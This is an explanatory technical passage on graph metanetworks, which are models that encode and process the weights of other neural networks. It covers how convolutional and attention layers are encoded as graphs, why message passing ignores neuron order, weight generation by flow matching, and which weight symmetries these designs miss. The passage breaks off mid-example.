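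Larger images make this impractical. A layer with 3 × 3 filters, 16 input channels and 32 output channels has 3 × 3 × 16 × 32 = 4,608 weights, excluding biases. On a 32 × 32 image with a border of zeros, it uses every weight at each of 1,024 positions. That is 4,718,592 uses, or about 4.5 million without the multiplications by border zeros. Doubling the image's height and width would roughly quadruple the number of uses, while the weights would stay the same.

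Lim and colleagues avoid this with a parameter graph, which has one node per channel and one edge per parameter. Nine parallel edges join each input channel to each output channel, and every edge carries one weight and the coordinates of its position in the filter. The three encodings of the layer compare as follows:

| Encoding | Nodes | Edges | Features per edge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural graph | 48 | 512 | 9 weights |
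| Parameter graph | 48 | 4,608 | 1 weight and its position |
| Computation graph | 49,152 | 4,718,592 | 1 weight |

The neural graph and the parameter graph contain the same 4,608 numbers, and neither depends on image size. The neural graph has fewer edges, which saves computation if all filters have the same size. The parameter graph needs no padding or maximum filter size, since a larger filter only adds more edges. However, a metanetwork that has never been trained on 7 × 7 filters cannot have learned what the outer coordinates mean.

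The computation graph has a theoretical advantage because it follows the network's calculation exactly. Lim and colleagues' proof that rearranging nodes leaves the function unchanged applies to computation graphs, with the extra condition that edges sharing a weight must still share one afterwards. They expect the result to hold for parameter graphs too, but have not proved it. For fully connected networks, the two graphs are the same, so the proof covers both.

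The parameter graph also represents biases as edges. Each layer has an extra node, called a bias node, with an edge to every neuron in the layer. Each edge's value is the bias of the neuron it connects to, so the bias node acts like a neuron that always outputs 1. The small network would gain two bias nodes and three edges, and each of these edges would have the value 0.

Lim and colleagues encode biases as edges from a bias node, rather than storing them on the neurons, because this lets the biases of a layer influence one another sooner. Graph neural networks work by message passing, in which every node updates itself from its neighbours and the edges to them. Suppose a metanetwork needs the sum of a layer's biases to update each of them. The bias node can collect the sum in one update, and the edges can use it immediately. If the biases are stored on the neurons, which have no edges to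 each other, the information has to travel through another layer and back, which takes at least two updates.

Parallel edges can also represent other kinds of shared weights. The equivariant layer of Zaheer and colleagues, described earlier, uses one weight for each element and another for the sum over all elements. With several channels, it has such a pair of weights for every combination of input and output channel, so its parameter graph has two edges, marked by type, from each input channel to each output channel. A layer from 2 channels to 3 has 12 edges, whatever the size of the set.

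Lim and colleagues wrote a program that turns a model defined in PyTorch, a common programming library, into a graph. It converts each supported layer and joins the results. It can also turn a graph back into a working network, which is necessary if a metanetwork is meant to change weights and not just read them.

### Attention heads

Transformers, the architecture behind language models, are harder to encode. Each attention layer has several heads, and each head has its own query, key and value matrices, which work as they do in the Set Transformer described earlier. A final matrix combines the heads' outputs.

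Kofinas and colleagues use one node for each entry of the input, of each attention head's vectors, and of the output. Each edge from an input node to a head's node has a query weight, a key weight and a value weight as its features. Comparing queries with keys involves no parameters, so they leave this step out of the graph and expect the metanetwork to learn its effect. They did not test this design on transformers. Lim and colleagues use a similar graph and included small transformers with two heads in their experiments.

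*Accelerating Training with Neuron Interaction and Nowcasting Networks* (Knyazev, Moudgil et al., 2024) shows that this graph gets the symmetries of attention wrong in two ways. Its example has two heads with three entries each. To compare two positions, each head multiplies matching entries of its own query and key and adds the three products.

Suppose the products are 1, 2 and 3 in the first head and 4, 5 and 6 in the second, so the heads' scores are their sums, 6 and 15. Reordering entries within a head leaves both scores unchanged. But swapping the third entry of the first head with the first entry of the second changes the scores to 7 and 14, and the layer computes something else. In the graph, this swap only renumbers two nodes, so two different networks get the same encoding.

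The opposite error is to give different graphs to networks that compute the same function. An attention head never combines its query or key entries with its value entries position by position, so the queries and keys can be reordered together while the values stay in place. This reordering leaves the network's function unchanged but changes the graph, because the graph puts the query, key and value weights on the same edge.

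In the example, the graph treats all 6! = 720 orderings of the six nodes as equivalent, but only 72 of them keep the heads intact. It also captures only 72 of the 2,592 reorderings that preserve the function for any choice of weights. Each head has 3! orders for its queries and keys and 3! for its values, and the two heads can trade places, which gives 36 × 36 × 2 = 2,592.

Knyazev and colleagues fix the first problem by adding a node for each head and joining it to that head's entries, so that moving an entry to another head changes the graph. They fix the second by putting query, key and value weights on separate edges and marking each edge with its type. They built such graphs for the language models GPT-2 and Llama to predict how weights will change during training.

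Lim and colleagues had suggested a simpler fix for the first problem, labeling each node with the number of its head. Wolanowsky, Bar-Shalom and colleagues (2026), in *Graph Metanetworks for Transformer Based Language Models*, point out that this breaks another symmetry. Whole heads can be swapped, so numbering them has the same drawback as numbering hidden neurons. A head node shows which entries belong together without putting the heads in order.

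Wolanowsky and colleagues extend the graph to complete language models. Every block reads from and adds to the same running list of numbers, called the residual stream, so all blocks must use the same order for its entries. They record this shared order with parameter-free edges between matching nodes in different layers. One version of their graph also accounts for symmetries of attention that go beyond reordering.

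Wolanowsky and colleagues treat the vocabulary differently from ordinary inputs and outputs. A language model has one table that turns words, or pieces of words, into vectors and another that turns vectors back into words. Rather than label each word, they link its entries in the two tables and allow words to trade places if they do so in both. Swapping "cat" and "dog" this way produces a model that uses each word as the original used the other. The two models compute the same function only up to a renaming of words, so the encoding cannot support a task that depends on which word is which.

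*Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* splits an attention layer into three steps that follow the order of the calculation. The middle step represents the comparison of queries and keys, which Kofinas and colleagues leave out. It adds new nodes, which start at zero, for each head's result.

### One metanetwork for many architectures

A graph neural network applies the same functions at every node and edge, so it can process graphs of any size and shape. The layers of Navon and colleagues' metanetwork, by contrast, are designed for one fixed architecture. To use the flexibility of graph networks, Kofinas and colleagues built a collection of networks with 2 to 5 layers, 4 to 32 channels per layer, three filter sizes and six choices of activation function. Lim and colleagues built a more varied collection of about 30,000 image classifiers of five kinds, including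 convolutional networks, ResNets and transformers, with 970 to 87,658 parameters each. They trained a single metanetwork on 15,000 of these classifiers and kept the rest for validation and testing.

*CrossGMN* (2026) uses graph metanetworks to turn a trained network into one with a different architecture. This requires more than reading networks with different architectures, because the weights of the input and output networks no longer correspond one to one.

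A metanetwork that can process an unfamiliar network may still give a poor answer. *Transferable Graph Metanetworks* (2026) notes that earlier tests on networks somewhat wider than those in the training set had only limited success. One likely reason is that a node in a wider layer adds up more messages, so its totals can fall outside the range covered in training.

Some encoding choices also limit which networks a metanetwork can handle without further training. If the maximum filter size is 7 × 7, an 11 × 11 filter does not fit on an edge, and raising the maximum changes the number of features, so at least part of the metanetwork must be retrained. Similarly, if all the networks in a zoo have ten outputs and at most five layers, the metanetwork has no trained label for an eleventh output or a sixth layer. It also has no trained label for an activation function missing from its list. Adding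 a label lets the encoding describe such a network, but the metanetwork must still be trained to use it.

Large networks are hard to process as parameter graphs because the graph has one edge for every parameter, and a graph neural network usually computes a vector for each edge. With vectors of 64 numbers, a network with one million weights requires 64 million numbers at every step. Lim and colleagues argue that existing methods for very large graphs could handle networks with billions of parameters, but they did not test this.

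## How graph models read an encoded network

A graph neural network assigns a vector to every node and edge of an encoded network and updates these vectors over several rounds. At the start, a node's vector contains its bias and label, and an edge's vector contains its weight. After the last round, the model can use the node vectors to produce an output for the whole network and the edge vectors to produce an output for each weight.

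### One round of message passing

Write $v_i$ for the vector of node $i$, and $e_{ij}$ for the vector of the edge that runs from node $j$ to node $i$. A round has three steps:

1. For every edge, a small network $\phi_m$ computes a message from the edge's vector and the vectors of its two nodes.
2. Every node adds up the messages from its incoming edges, and a second network $\phi_u$ combines the total with the node's own vector.
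3. A third network $\phi_e$ updates every edge from its own vector and those of its two nodes.

In formulas, with a prime for the updated vectors,

$$v_i' = \phi_u\Big(v_i,\; \sum_j \phi_m(v_i, e_{ij}, v_j)\Big), \qquad e_{ij}' = \phi_e(v_i, e_{ij}, v_j).$$

Each node thus applies a Deep Sets function to a set of pairs, with $\phi_m$ as the inner network and $\phi_u$ as the outer one. Each pair consists of a connection's weight and the vector of the neuron the connection comes from.

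The set encoding that pairs each weight with its sending neuron does the same, but it goes through the layers once, from first to last. Message passing updates all nodes at the same time, in repeated rounds. After one round, a node's vector depends only on its direct neighbours, and each further round extends this reach by one connection.

### Two rounds by hand

The graph of $f(x) = 3\,\mathrm{relu}(x) + 5\,\mathrm{relu}(-x)$ is small enough to work through by hand. In this example, each node's vector is a single number that starts at 1. A message is the edge's weight times the sender's value, and each node replaces its value with the sum of its incoming messages. The input node, which has no incoming edges, keeps its value of 1.

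In the first round, $h_1$ receives 1 × 1 = 1, $h_2$ receives −1 × 1 = −1, and $y$ receives 3 × 1 + 5 × 1 = 8. In the second round, the hidden nodes receive the same messages again, but $y$ now receives 3 × 1 + 5 × (−1) = −2. The table adds the reordered copy and the network with a different function:

| Network | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y$ after round 1 | $y$ after round 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original (1, −1, 3, 5) | 1 | −1 | 8 | −2 |
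| Reordered copy (−1, 1, 5, 3) | −1 | 1 | 8 | −2 |
| Different function (1, −1, 5, 3) | 1 | −1 | 8 | 2 |

Swapping the neurons swaps the values of the hidden nodes and leaves $y$ unchanged in both rounds. After one round, $y$ is 8 for all three networks because it is only the sum of the outgoing weights. The second round multiplies each outgoing weight by a value derived from the same neuron's incoming weight, so $y$ then differs between the two functions.

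The edges reorder in the same way as the nodes. Suppose the second round's edge update multiplies each weight by its sender's value. The outgoing weights 3 and 5 become 3 and −5 in the original, while 5 and 3 become −5 and 3 in the copy, so each new value stays with its neuron.

### Why neuron order has no effect

The general proof takes only a few lines. Suppose a neuron permutation moves node $i$ to position $\pi(i)$. With a tilde for the reordered graph,

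$$\tilde v_{\pi(i)} = v_i, \qquad \tilde e_{\pi(i)\pi(j)} = e_{ij}.$$

The labels satisfy this too, since the hidden nodes of a layer share one label and the input and output nodes stay in place. The message from node $\pi(j)$ to node $\pi(i)$ is then

$$\phi_m(\tilde v_{\pi(i)}, \tilde e_{\pi(i)\pi(j)}, \tilde v_{\pi(j)}) = \phi_m(v_i, e_{ij}, v_j).$$

Node $\pi(i)$ therefore receives the same messages as node $i$ in the original graph, perhaps in a different order. The sum does not depend on their order, so $\phi_u$ gets the same inputs and $\tilde v'_{\pi(i)} = v'_i$. Similarly, $\tilde e'_{\pi(i)\pi(j)} = e'_{ij}$. After the round, the two graphs still differ only by $\pi$, so the same argument applies to the next round. The metanetwork is therefore equivariant after any number of rounds, even with untrained weights.

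Adding up the final node vectors makes the output invariant to node order, because reordering the nodes only reorders the terms of the sum. *Universal Neural Functionals* describes a similar last step for metanetworks that work directly on weight matrices. That step sums each layer's array of weights over all its dimensions and concatenates the totals.

To classify implicit neural representations (INRs), Kofinas and colleagues, in *Graph Neural Networks for Learning Equivariant Representations of Neural Networks*, join the vectors of the output nodes end to end instead of summing, and pass the result to a classifier. Neuron permutations leave the output nodes in place, so the classifier's output is invariant. But the classifier can use only information that has reached the output nodes. If messages travel only forwards, information about the first layer's weights in a ten-layer network takes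 ten rounds to get there. The graph network in the paper runs four rounds, which is enough for networks with up to four layers of weights.

### Adapting graph networks to weights

Kofinas and colleagues started from the graph network in *Principal Neighbourhood Aggregation for Graph Nets*, which combines several kinds of pooling. This network takes edge features as input but never updates them. They added the edge update $\phi_e$ because nearly all the information in a neural graph is on the edges, and a task such as editing an INR needs a new value for each weight.

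They also changed the message to make multiplication easy. When a neural network runs, each connection multiplies a weight by the sending neuron's output. A message network that receives both numbers in one list has to learn to approximate their product. The new message has the multiplication built in:

$$m_{ij} = \phi_{\text{scale}}(e_{ij}) \odot \phi_m(v_i, v_j) + \phi_{\text{shift}}(e_{ij}).$$

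If $\phi_{\text{scale}}$ returns the weight, $\phi_m$ returns the sender's value and $\phi_{\text{shift}}$ returns zero, the message is the weight times the sender's value. If $\phi_u$ then adds the bias and applies ReLU at the hidden nodes, the graph model computes the input network's output. With 2 at the input node of the small network, the first round gives $h_1 = 2$ and $h_2 = 0$, and the second gives $y = 6$, which is $f(2)$. Training can produce other functions, but these simple ones are enough for the graph model to run the input network.

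With only forward edges, $h_1$ in the small network never receives information about its outgoing weight of 3, because that edge leads away from it. The pruning rule in the first section deletes the hidden neuron with the smaller outgoing weight, so a metanetwork has to pass that weight back to decide what to do with the neuron's incoming weight. Kofinas and colleagues therefore offer optional reversed edges, which carry the same weights in the opposite direction. Their graph network uses them for editing INRs.

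Before any of this, they standardise the weights with one mean and one standard deviation per layer. If the small network's second layer has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1, the weights 3 and 5 become −1 and 1, whatever the order of the neurons.

Their second model is a transformer, in which every node attends to every other node. Standard attention uses only node vectors, so it would leave out the weights. Kofinas and colleagues instead use relational attention, a variant that also uses edge vectors. They modify it so that the value node $j$ sends to node $i$ is a function of the edge multiplied by a function of node $j$'s vector, as in the message above. The proof of equivariance also applies to this model, because each attention weight depends only on the contents of the nodes and edges involved.

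Attention lets information cross the whole input network in one step, but it takes more computation because it also compares the many pairs of nodes that no weight connects. In a test on small image-classifying transformers, *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space* measured 447 MB of peak memory for the relational transformer and 54 MB for the graph network, which had about the same number of parameters.

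### Probe features

Kofinas and colleagues also tested the probe features described earlier, which are every neuron's outputs for a few learned inputs shared across all the networks being analyzed. These features stay the same under any parameter change that preserves what every hidden and output neuron computes.

Adding 64 probe inputs raised the graph network's accuracy in classifying implicit neural representations (INRs) of MNIST images from 91.4% to 94.7%, and the transformer's from 92.4% to 97.3%.

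Part of this gain may have little to do with reading weights, because an INR's output for each probe input gives the brightness at one point of the picture. An MNIST image has 784 pixels, and 64 well-chosen points show a good deal of a digit. The outputs of the hidden neurons add information too, but the experiment does not separate the two contributions. Kofinas and colleagues did not use probe features when predicting the accuracy of image classifiers.

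### Removing the node labels

Removing the learned labels for inputs, outputs and layers lowered accuracy on the MNIST INRs by 7.5 points to 83.9% for the graph network, and by 14.5 points to 77.9% for the transformer. Neither model used probe features in this comparison.

The test removed all the labels at once, so it does not show which ones matter most. Without input labels, the two coordinates of an image become interchangeable. An INR with its two inputs swapped stores the picture mirrored along its diagonal, but its unlabelled graph is the same as the original's. Without layer labels, the models must infer a node's depth from its connections. This is probably harder for the transformer, since attention joins all pairs of nodes and only the edge vectors indicate which pairs are connected in the encoded network.

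### Linear layers with tied weights

Before graph metanetworks, researchers applied linear layers with tied coefficients directly to a network's weights. These equivariant layers have far fewer coefficients to train than ordinary linear layers because many entries of their matrices must be equal.

In a network with one input, one output and no biases, write $a_i$ for the incoming weight of hidden neuron $i$ and $c_i$ for its outgoing weight. An equivariant linear layer must compute each new outgoing weight as

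$$c_i' = \alpha a_i + \beta c_i + \gamma \sum_j a_j + \delta \sum_j c_j,$$

with the same four coefficients for every neuron. The new incoming weights have the same form with four coefficients of their own. The whole layer therefore has eight, whatever the number of hidden neurons. For 512 hidden neurons, an unrestricted layer would have 1,024 × 1,024 = 1,048,576.

The term $\alpha a_i$ preserves the wiring because it combines the two weights of the same neuron. With $\alpha = 4$, $\beta = 1$ and $\gamma = \delta = 0$, the outgoing weights 3 and 5 of the original network become 3 + 4 = 7 and 5 − 4 = 1. In the network (1, −1, 5, 3), which computes a different function, the new values are 9 and −1. Both pairs add up to 8, so a linear layer followed by a sum does not distinguish the two networks. With a ReLU in between, the −1 becomes 0 and the sums are 8 and 9. Metanetworks of this kind therefore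 alternate equivariant linear layers with activation functions.

Navon and colleagues worked out every possible equivariant linear layer for fully connected networks of any depth, and call their metanetwork a DWSNet, for deep weight-space network. They divide the layer's matrix into blocks, one for each pair of parameter groups, where a group is one weight matrix or one bias vector. A network with three layers of weights has six groups and so 36 blocks. The blocks that turn old biases into new ones show the principle:

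- From a hidden layer to itself, the block is the equivariant layer of Zaheer and colleagues, with one coefficient for the old bias and one for the layer's sum.
- From one hidden layer to another, the block adds up all the biases, multiplies the total by a single coefficient, and gives every neuron in the other layer the result. The two layers can change order independently, so no neuron in one corresponds to a particular neuron in the other.
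- From the output layer to itself, the block is an ordinary matrix with no tied entries, since output neurons have a fixed order.

For a weight matrix between two hidden layers, each new entry combines the old entry, the sum of its row, the sum of its column and the sum of the whole matrix. Each of these four terms has one coefficient, whatever the size of the matrix. Neighbouring weight matrices also contribute sums for the individual neurons they share with this matrix, while hidden matrices further away contribute only their totals. Navon and colleagues proved that this list of terms is complete by showing that their design has as many independent coefficients for each block as the symmetry allows.

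*Permutation Equivariant Neural Functionals* (2023), by Zhou and colleagues, lists the tied coefficients case by case for a similar metanetwork, the neural functional network (NFN). Because the inputs have a fixed order, the block that uses first-layer weights to update the same layer's biases has two coefficients for each input, one for the weight of the neuron being updated and one for the other neurons' weights. That makes 1,018 coefficients for Berthold's networks, which have 509 input features. Another version of NFN also ignores the order of inputs and outputs, and labels can then restore that order, as they do in graphs.

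These layers suit only one architecture, and Navon and colleagues suggest sharing coefficients between the inner layers so that they can handle others. Depth is a harder limit than width because the coefficients for hidden layers do not depend on width, while an additional layer creates new blocks that have no trained coefficients. Navon and colleagues also had trouble training DWSNets on some tasks, which they attribute to the choice of starting weights, and they describe the implementation as somewhat complicated.

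A graph network avoids these blocks by applying the same functions to every layer, which leaves fewer parameters for each layer of the input network. On MNIST INRs, the transformer built by Kofinas and colleagues had lower test error than DWSNet at points in training where the two fitted the training data equally well. These results suggest that sharing functions across layers is not too restrictive when all input networks have the same architecture, which Kofinas and colleagues had thought it might be.

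### Updating the graph in the order of inference

A network computes its layers one after another, but message passing updates them all at once. According to *Dynamic Neural Graph Encoding of Inference Processes in Deep Weight Space*, this mismatch makes it hard for a graph network to imitate the computation. Its example is a network with one neuron per layer, no activation function, weights of 3 and 5, and biases of 2 and 1, so the output is 1 + 5(2 + 3x).

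Suppose the input node holds $x$, the hidden node holds its bias of 2, and the output node holds its bias of 1. The weight into the hidden node is 3, and the weight into the output node is 5. In each round, every node adds the weight times the sender's value to its own value. The first round correctly gives the hidden node $2 + 3x$. But the output node updates in the same round, using the hidden node's old value of 2, and gets $1 + 5 \times 2 = 11$. In the second round it adds $5(2 + 3x)$ to 11 instead of to 1, so the result is 10 too high. The output node's bias cannot be recovered from 11 alone, because other combinations of weights and biases also give 11.

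The example depends on each node having only one number. In practice, each node has a vector of about 64 numbers, so the metanetwork can keep the bias in one entry while it changes the others. Kofinas and colleagues describe a solution in which each node keeps its starting features until the round that matches its layer. An ordinary graph network can therefore imitate the computation, but how easily it learns to do so in training is an open question.

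The 2026 paper's alternative, a dynamic neural graph, changes as the metanetwork processes it. At each step, the graph contains only two neighbouring layers and the edges between them. The nodes of the new layer receive messages from the previous layer and combine them with their own biases. The metanetwork then deletes the previous layer and adds the next one. With $s_j$ for the finished vector of a sending node, each node updates once:

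$$s_i = \phi_u\Big(\sum_j \phi_m(e_{ij}, s_j),\; v_i\Big).$$

In the example, the output node still holds its bias of 1 when the hidden node's final value arrives, so the result is correct. The formula has the same form as the set encoding that pairs each weight with its sending neuron and processes the layers in order, and the two approaches lead to essentially the same metanetwork.

The paper compares static and dynamic graphs by training a model of each kind to predict the output of every neuron in 1,000 three-layer networks with random weights. Both models used the same kinds of message and update functions. On 500 new networks, they did about equally well for the first layer, but the static model's error grew with each layer after that, while the dynamic model's stayed low.

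Without probe features, the dynamic model classified 96.6% of MNIST INRs correctly, against 83.4% for the static transformer and 79.6% for the static graph network. For INRs of CIFAR-10 photographs, the figures were 54.0%, 44.7% and 43.9%. The paper excluded probe features because they supply the results of running the network, which would hide the weakness being tested. But Kofinas and colleagues reported 92.4% and 91.4% for the same two static designs on another collection of MNIST INRs, also without probe features. The size of the dynamic model's advantage therefore seems to depend a lot on the collection or the training.

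Layer labels add little to a dynamic graph, since the order of the steps already indicates depth. Adding them to the paper's full classification system left accuracy at 98.6% on MNIST and raised it from 73.2% to 73.5% on CIFAR-10. The dynamic graph model also uses little memory, at 25 MB in the test where the relational transformer needed 447 MB. But information flows only forwards, so a hidden node's vector never reflects its outgoing weights. The model also doesn't update edges, and the paper says static graphs with edge updates may be better for editing weights.

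### Generating weights without alignment

Edge updates also make it possible to generate new networks. Piven, Eitan and colleagues (2026), in *Permutation-Equivariant Flow Matching for Alignment-Free Neural Weight Generation*, trained a graph metanetwork to turn random numbers into working weights. Each training example mixes a list of random noise $w_0$ with the weights $w_1$ of a trained network:

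$$w_t = (1-t)\,w_0 + t\,w_1,$$

where $t$ is a random number between 0 and 1. The metanetwork receives the mixture and has to predict the difference $w_1 - w_0$, which is the direction from the noise to the weights. To generate a network, it starts from fresh noise and follows its own predictions in small steps. Besides node and edge vectors, it has one vector for the whole graph, which collects information from all nodes and edges and passes it back to them in the next round.

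Earlier generators mostly relied on aligned networks or on networks saved during a single training run. Piven and colleagues prove that alignment cannot change the expected training error of an equivariant generator. Suppose alignment replaces $w_1$ with its reordered copy $Pw_1$, where $P$ is the matrix of a neuron permutation. If the noise changes to $Pw_0$ as well, the mixture becomes $Pw_t$. With $\Psi$ for the metanetwork, equivariance gives

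$$\lVert \Psi(Pw_t) - P(w_1 - w_0)\rVert^2 = \lVert P\big(\Psi(w_t) - (w_1 - w_0)\big)\rVert^2 = \lVert \Psi(w_t) - (w_1 - w_0)\rVert^2.$$

The last step holds because reordering a vector does not change its length. The noise $Pw_0$ is as likely as $w_0$, since the entries of $w_0$ are independent and identically distributed. The error averaged over the noise is therefore the same for the aligned and the unaligned network.

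The test used 10,000 small MNIST classifiers trained from different random seeds, with an average accuracy of 95.9%. The generated networks averaged 94.4% when the generator was trained on the unaligned collection and 94.3% when it was trained on the aligned one. Networks from DeepWeightFlow, a generator without built-in equivariance, averaged 72.9% with alignment and 10.9% without it, which is close to guessing.

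A generator could also reach high accuracy by copying its training data. Piven and colleagues therefore matched the neurons of each generated network to those of the training networks and computed its cosine similarity to the closest training network. The average was 0.553, almost the same as the 0.557 between the training networks. A competing method produced networks with 93.9% accuracy, but their similarity of 0.941 suggests they were close to copies.

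The same approach works across architectures. One generator, trained on 100,000 networks for 20 classification tasks, produced networks with an average accuracy of 82.2%, compared with 83.2% for the training collection. Its networks with hidden layers half as wide and one and a half times as wide averaged 79.0% and 82.4%, although the training collection included neither width.

All these networks are small. The MNIST classifiers have only 26,506 parameters, but Piven and colleagues still made their graphs smaller to save computation. They stored the 784 incoming weights of each neuron in the first hidden layer as features of its node, which left only 1,386 parameters to represent as edges. This preserves the symmetry because the input pixels have a fixed order. They left larger networks to future work because dense graphs take a lot of memory and computation.

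## What these models can compute and which symmetries they miss

A metanetwork that ignores neuron order must give the same output for every reordered copy of a network. This deliberately excludes many functions, but might also exclude useful ones. The expressive power of a metanetwork design is the range of functions it can approximate as closely as desired, given enough size and the right parameters. A network's parameters also have arbitrary features other than neuron order, and most designs handle the others only through training.

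### Functions of behaviour and functions of weights

Some properties of a network, such as its accuracy, depend only on the function it computes. Others, such as the sum of its squared weights, depend on the weights themselves. The original network (1, −1, 3, 5) computes 3 relu(x) + 5 relu(−x). The network (2, −1, 1.5, 5) computes 1.5 relu(2x) + 5 relu(−x), which is the same function, but its squared weights add up to 32.25 instead of 36.

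Dayan and colleagues combine this distinction with the one between invariant and equivariant tasks:

| The answer depends on | One answer per network | A changed network |
|---|---|---|
| Only the function | Predicting accuracy, classifying INRs | Editing the image an INR stores |
| The weights themselves | Sum of squared weights, curvature of the loss | Pruning by weight size, predicting gradients |

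The curvature of the loss describes how sharply the training error rises when the weights change slightly. In every case, the metanetwork's error must stay within a chosen margin for all input networks whose weights lie within fixed limits. When the task is to edit a function, Dayan and colleagues compare the edited network's outputs with the desired ones, because many different sets of weights would work equally well.

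### Running the input network

The first results concerned the forward pass, the calculation that turns a network's input into its output. Navon and colleagues proved that DWSNets, given the weights of a fully connected ReLU network and an input, can approximate that network's output as closely as desired. Lim and colleagues proved that graph metanetworks can compute the forward pass of any feedforward network from its computation graph. They expect a similar result for parameter graphs but have proved it only for fully connected networks, where the two graphs are the same.

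A metanetwork that can run its input network can distinguish any two networks that compute different functions. For example, the networks with weights (1, −1, 3, 5) and (1, −1, 5, 3) output 6 and 10 at $x = 2$, so computing the output at that point is enough to tell them apart. Navon and colleagues used this ability to show that, under some further assumptions, DWSNets can approximate functions that depend on a network's behaviour and don't change too quickly.

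Dayan and colleagues extended the result to every continuous function of behaviour with one answer per network. Their proof has two steps:

1. If no DWSNet gives two sets of weights different answers, the two networks must compute the same function, because some DWSNet could otherwise run both on an input where they differ.
2. A general theorem about equivariant networks then applies. It guarantees that a design can approximate any continuous target that takes equal values wherever the design cannot distinguish the inputs.

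Accuracy is not continuous because it jumps when a prediction switches class, so the theorem covers smoothed versions of accuracy or sets of networks that stay away from such jumps. The theorem guarantees only that suitable parameters exist. Dayan and colleagues leave open whether training finds them and how well the resulting model works on new networks.

### The main designs have equal power

Dayan and colleagues proved that several very different-looking designs can approximate exactly the same functions of a fully connected network's weights: DWSNets, both versions of the neural functional network (NFN), and the graph metanetworks of Lim and colleagues and of Kofinas and colleagues. They proved this by building the layers of one design out of the layers of another. Differences between these designs in experiments must therefore come from training, size or efficiency.

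The exception is the neural functional transformer (NFT), which applies a special form of attention to the weights. It matches the other models only when no two neurons in the same hidden layer have equal biases.

Despite this equivalence, the models can differ in practice. Lim and colleagues, for instance, needed a vector for the whole graph to prove that their metanetworks can reproduce an NFN, but they left that vector out of their experiments.

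### Where identical neurons cause trouble

Some functions of the weights are beyond all these designs, even though they ignore neuron order. The proof by Dayan and colleagues uses two networks whose weights are all 0 or 1. A pair of this kind has two hidden layers of four neurons. All the neurons in a layer have the same bias, the same weights from the inputs and the same weights to the outputs. The two networks differ only in the matrix between the hidden layers:

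$$\begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\1&1&0&0\\0&0&1&1\\0&0&1&1\end{pmatrix} \qquad \begin{pmatrix}1&1&0&0\\0&1&1&0\\0&0&1&1\\1&0&0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

The left matrix has rank 2 and the right one has rank 3, where rank is the number of linearly independent rows. Reordering neurons never changes the rank, so neither network is a reordered copy of the other. But every hidden neuron in both networks has two connections of weight 1 and two of weight 0 to the other hidden layer, so all the neurons in a layer receive the same messages in each round of message passing, in both networks. The metanetwork therefore gives the same output for both and cannot compute the rank.

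This does not contradict the theorem about behaviour, because the two networks compute the same function. The first hidden layer's neurons all output the same number, and each neuron in the next layer receives that number twice.

This problem does not arise if the biases within each hidden layer are all different, a condition that Dayan and colleagues call general position. The metanetwork can then approximate every continuous function of the weights that ignores neuron order, whether the task is invariant or equivariant. In the proof, the metanetwork sorts the neurons by bias and then treats the result as an ordinary flat vector.

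Random starting weights and training make exact ties between biases unlikely, but near-ties are still a problem because the proof relies on sorting. A metanetwork must react very sharply to tiny differences to sort nearly equal biases correctly, and training may never produce a metanetwork that does.

Exact ties become unavoidable in sufficiently wide layers when the network stores its parameters at low precision. With 4 bits, a bias can take only 16 values, so any layer with 17 or more neurons has at least two equal biases. Dayan and colleagues suggest that such networks may need more expressive metanetworks. Their condition is convenient, but others also work, which matters for networks without biases, like the small example.

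### When the output network is too small

Editing a function can also fail because most metanetworks return a network with the same architecture as the input, which may be too small to represent the edited function. A ReLU network with one input and one hidden layer of $n$ neurons computes a line with at most $n$ bends. Squeezing this line to half its width and drawing it twice, side by side, can produce $2n$ bends or more, which $n$ neurons cannot represent. Dayan and colleagues give the more natural example of zooming out from an image, which keeps the old scene at a smaller size and adds new surroundings.

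They prove that the limit disappears when the architecture is large enough, provided the biases are again all different. In practice, they have the metanetwork predict several networks and average their outputs. They tested this on thickening the strokes of MNIST digits represented as INRs. With eight networks instead of one, the mean squared error of Lim and colleagues' design fell from 0.0196 to 0.0106, and that of DWSNets from 0.0229 to 0.0136. The best earlier result was 0.0160.

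Averaging several predictions often reduces errors anyway, so extra capacity may not explain the whole gain. Metanetworks such as *CrossGMN*, which output a different architecture from the one they take as input, provide that capacity more directly.

### Rescaling and sign flips

The networks (1, −1, 3, 5) and (2, −1, 1.5, 5) compute the same function because ReLU has the property

$$\mathrm{relu}(az) = a\,\mathrm{relu}(z) \quad \text{for } a > 0.$$

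Multiplying a hidden neuron's incoming weights and bias by $a$ multiplies its output by $a$, and dividing its outgoing weights by $a$ cancels this. Each hidden neuron can have its own $a$, so a network has infinitely many rescaled copies but only finitely many reordered ones.

Rescaling changes the graph in a way that renaming nodes cannot undo. The path through the first hidden neuron has weights 1 and 3 in the original and 2 and 1.5 in the rescaled copy. In the two-round example of the previous section, the output node's value after the first round is 8 for the original and 6.5 for the copy.

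Tanh and sine both satisfy f(−z) = −f(z), so we can flip the signs of a neuron's incoming weights, bias and outgoing weights without changing the network's function. Two hidden layers of 32 neurons each allow 2⁶⁴, or about 1.8 × 10¹⁹, combinations of sign flips, on top of the reorderings. This symmetry matters for INRs, which often use sine.

*Scale Equivariant Graph Metanetworks* (Kalogeropoulos, Bouritsas and Panagakis, 2024) builds on a result by Godfrey and colleagues about which matrices applied before an activation function can be replaced by matrices applied after it. For most practical activations, these matrices can only reorder neurons and multiply each one by its own factor. Sine also has an additive symmetry. Because it is periodic, adding a whole period to a neuron's bias leaves the function unchanged.

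The theorem on behaviour implies that a metanetwork built to ignore only neuron order can still learn to give nearly the same answer for rescaled or sign-flipped copies of a network. It isn't guaranteed to, because it must learn these symmetries from examples, much as a flat-vector model must learn that neuron order doesn't matter.

Ignoring rescaling is also wrong for some tasks. For example, a pruning rule that deletes the hidden neuron with the smaller outgoing weight deletes the first neuron of (1, −1, 3, 5) but the second neuron of (0.5, −1, 6, 5), although both networks compute the same function. A metanetwork that treats these two networks as equivalent cannot learn this rule.

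### Invertible matrices in attention and adapters

Attention layers allow much larger changes. Write $x_i$ and $x_j$ for the input vectors at two positions, as rows, and $W_Q$ and $W_K$ for a head's query and key matrices. The head's score for the two positions, before scaling, is

$$(x_iW_Q)(x_jW_K)^\top = x_i\,W_QW_K^\top\,x_j^\top,$$

so only the product $W_QW_K^\top$ matters. For any invertible matrix $A$, we can replace $W_Q$ with $W_QA$ and $W_K$ with $W_K(A^{-1})^\top$, and $A$ cancels against its inverse. For example, the query (1, 2) and the key (3, 4) have the score 3 + 8 = 11. With

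$$A = \begin{pmatrix}1&1\\0&1\end{pmatrix}$$

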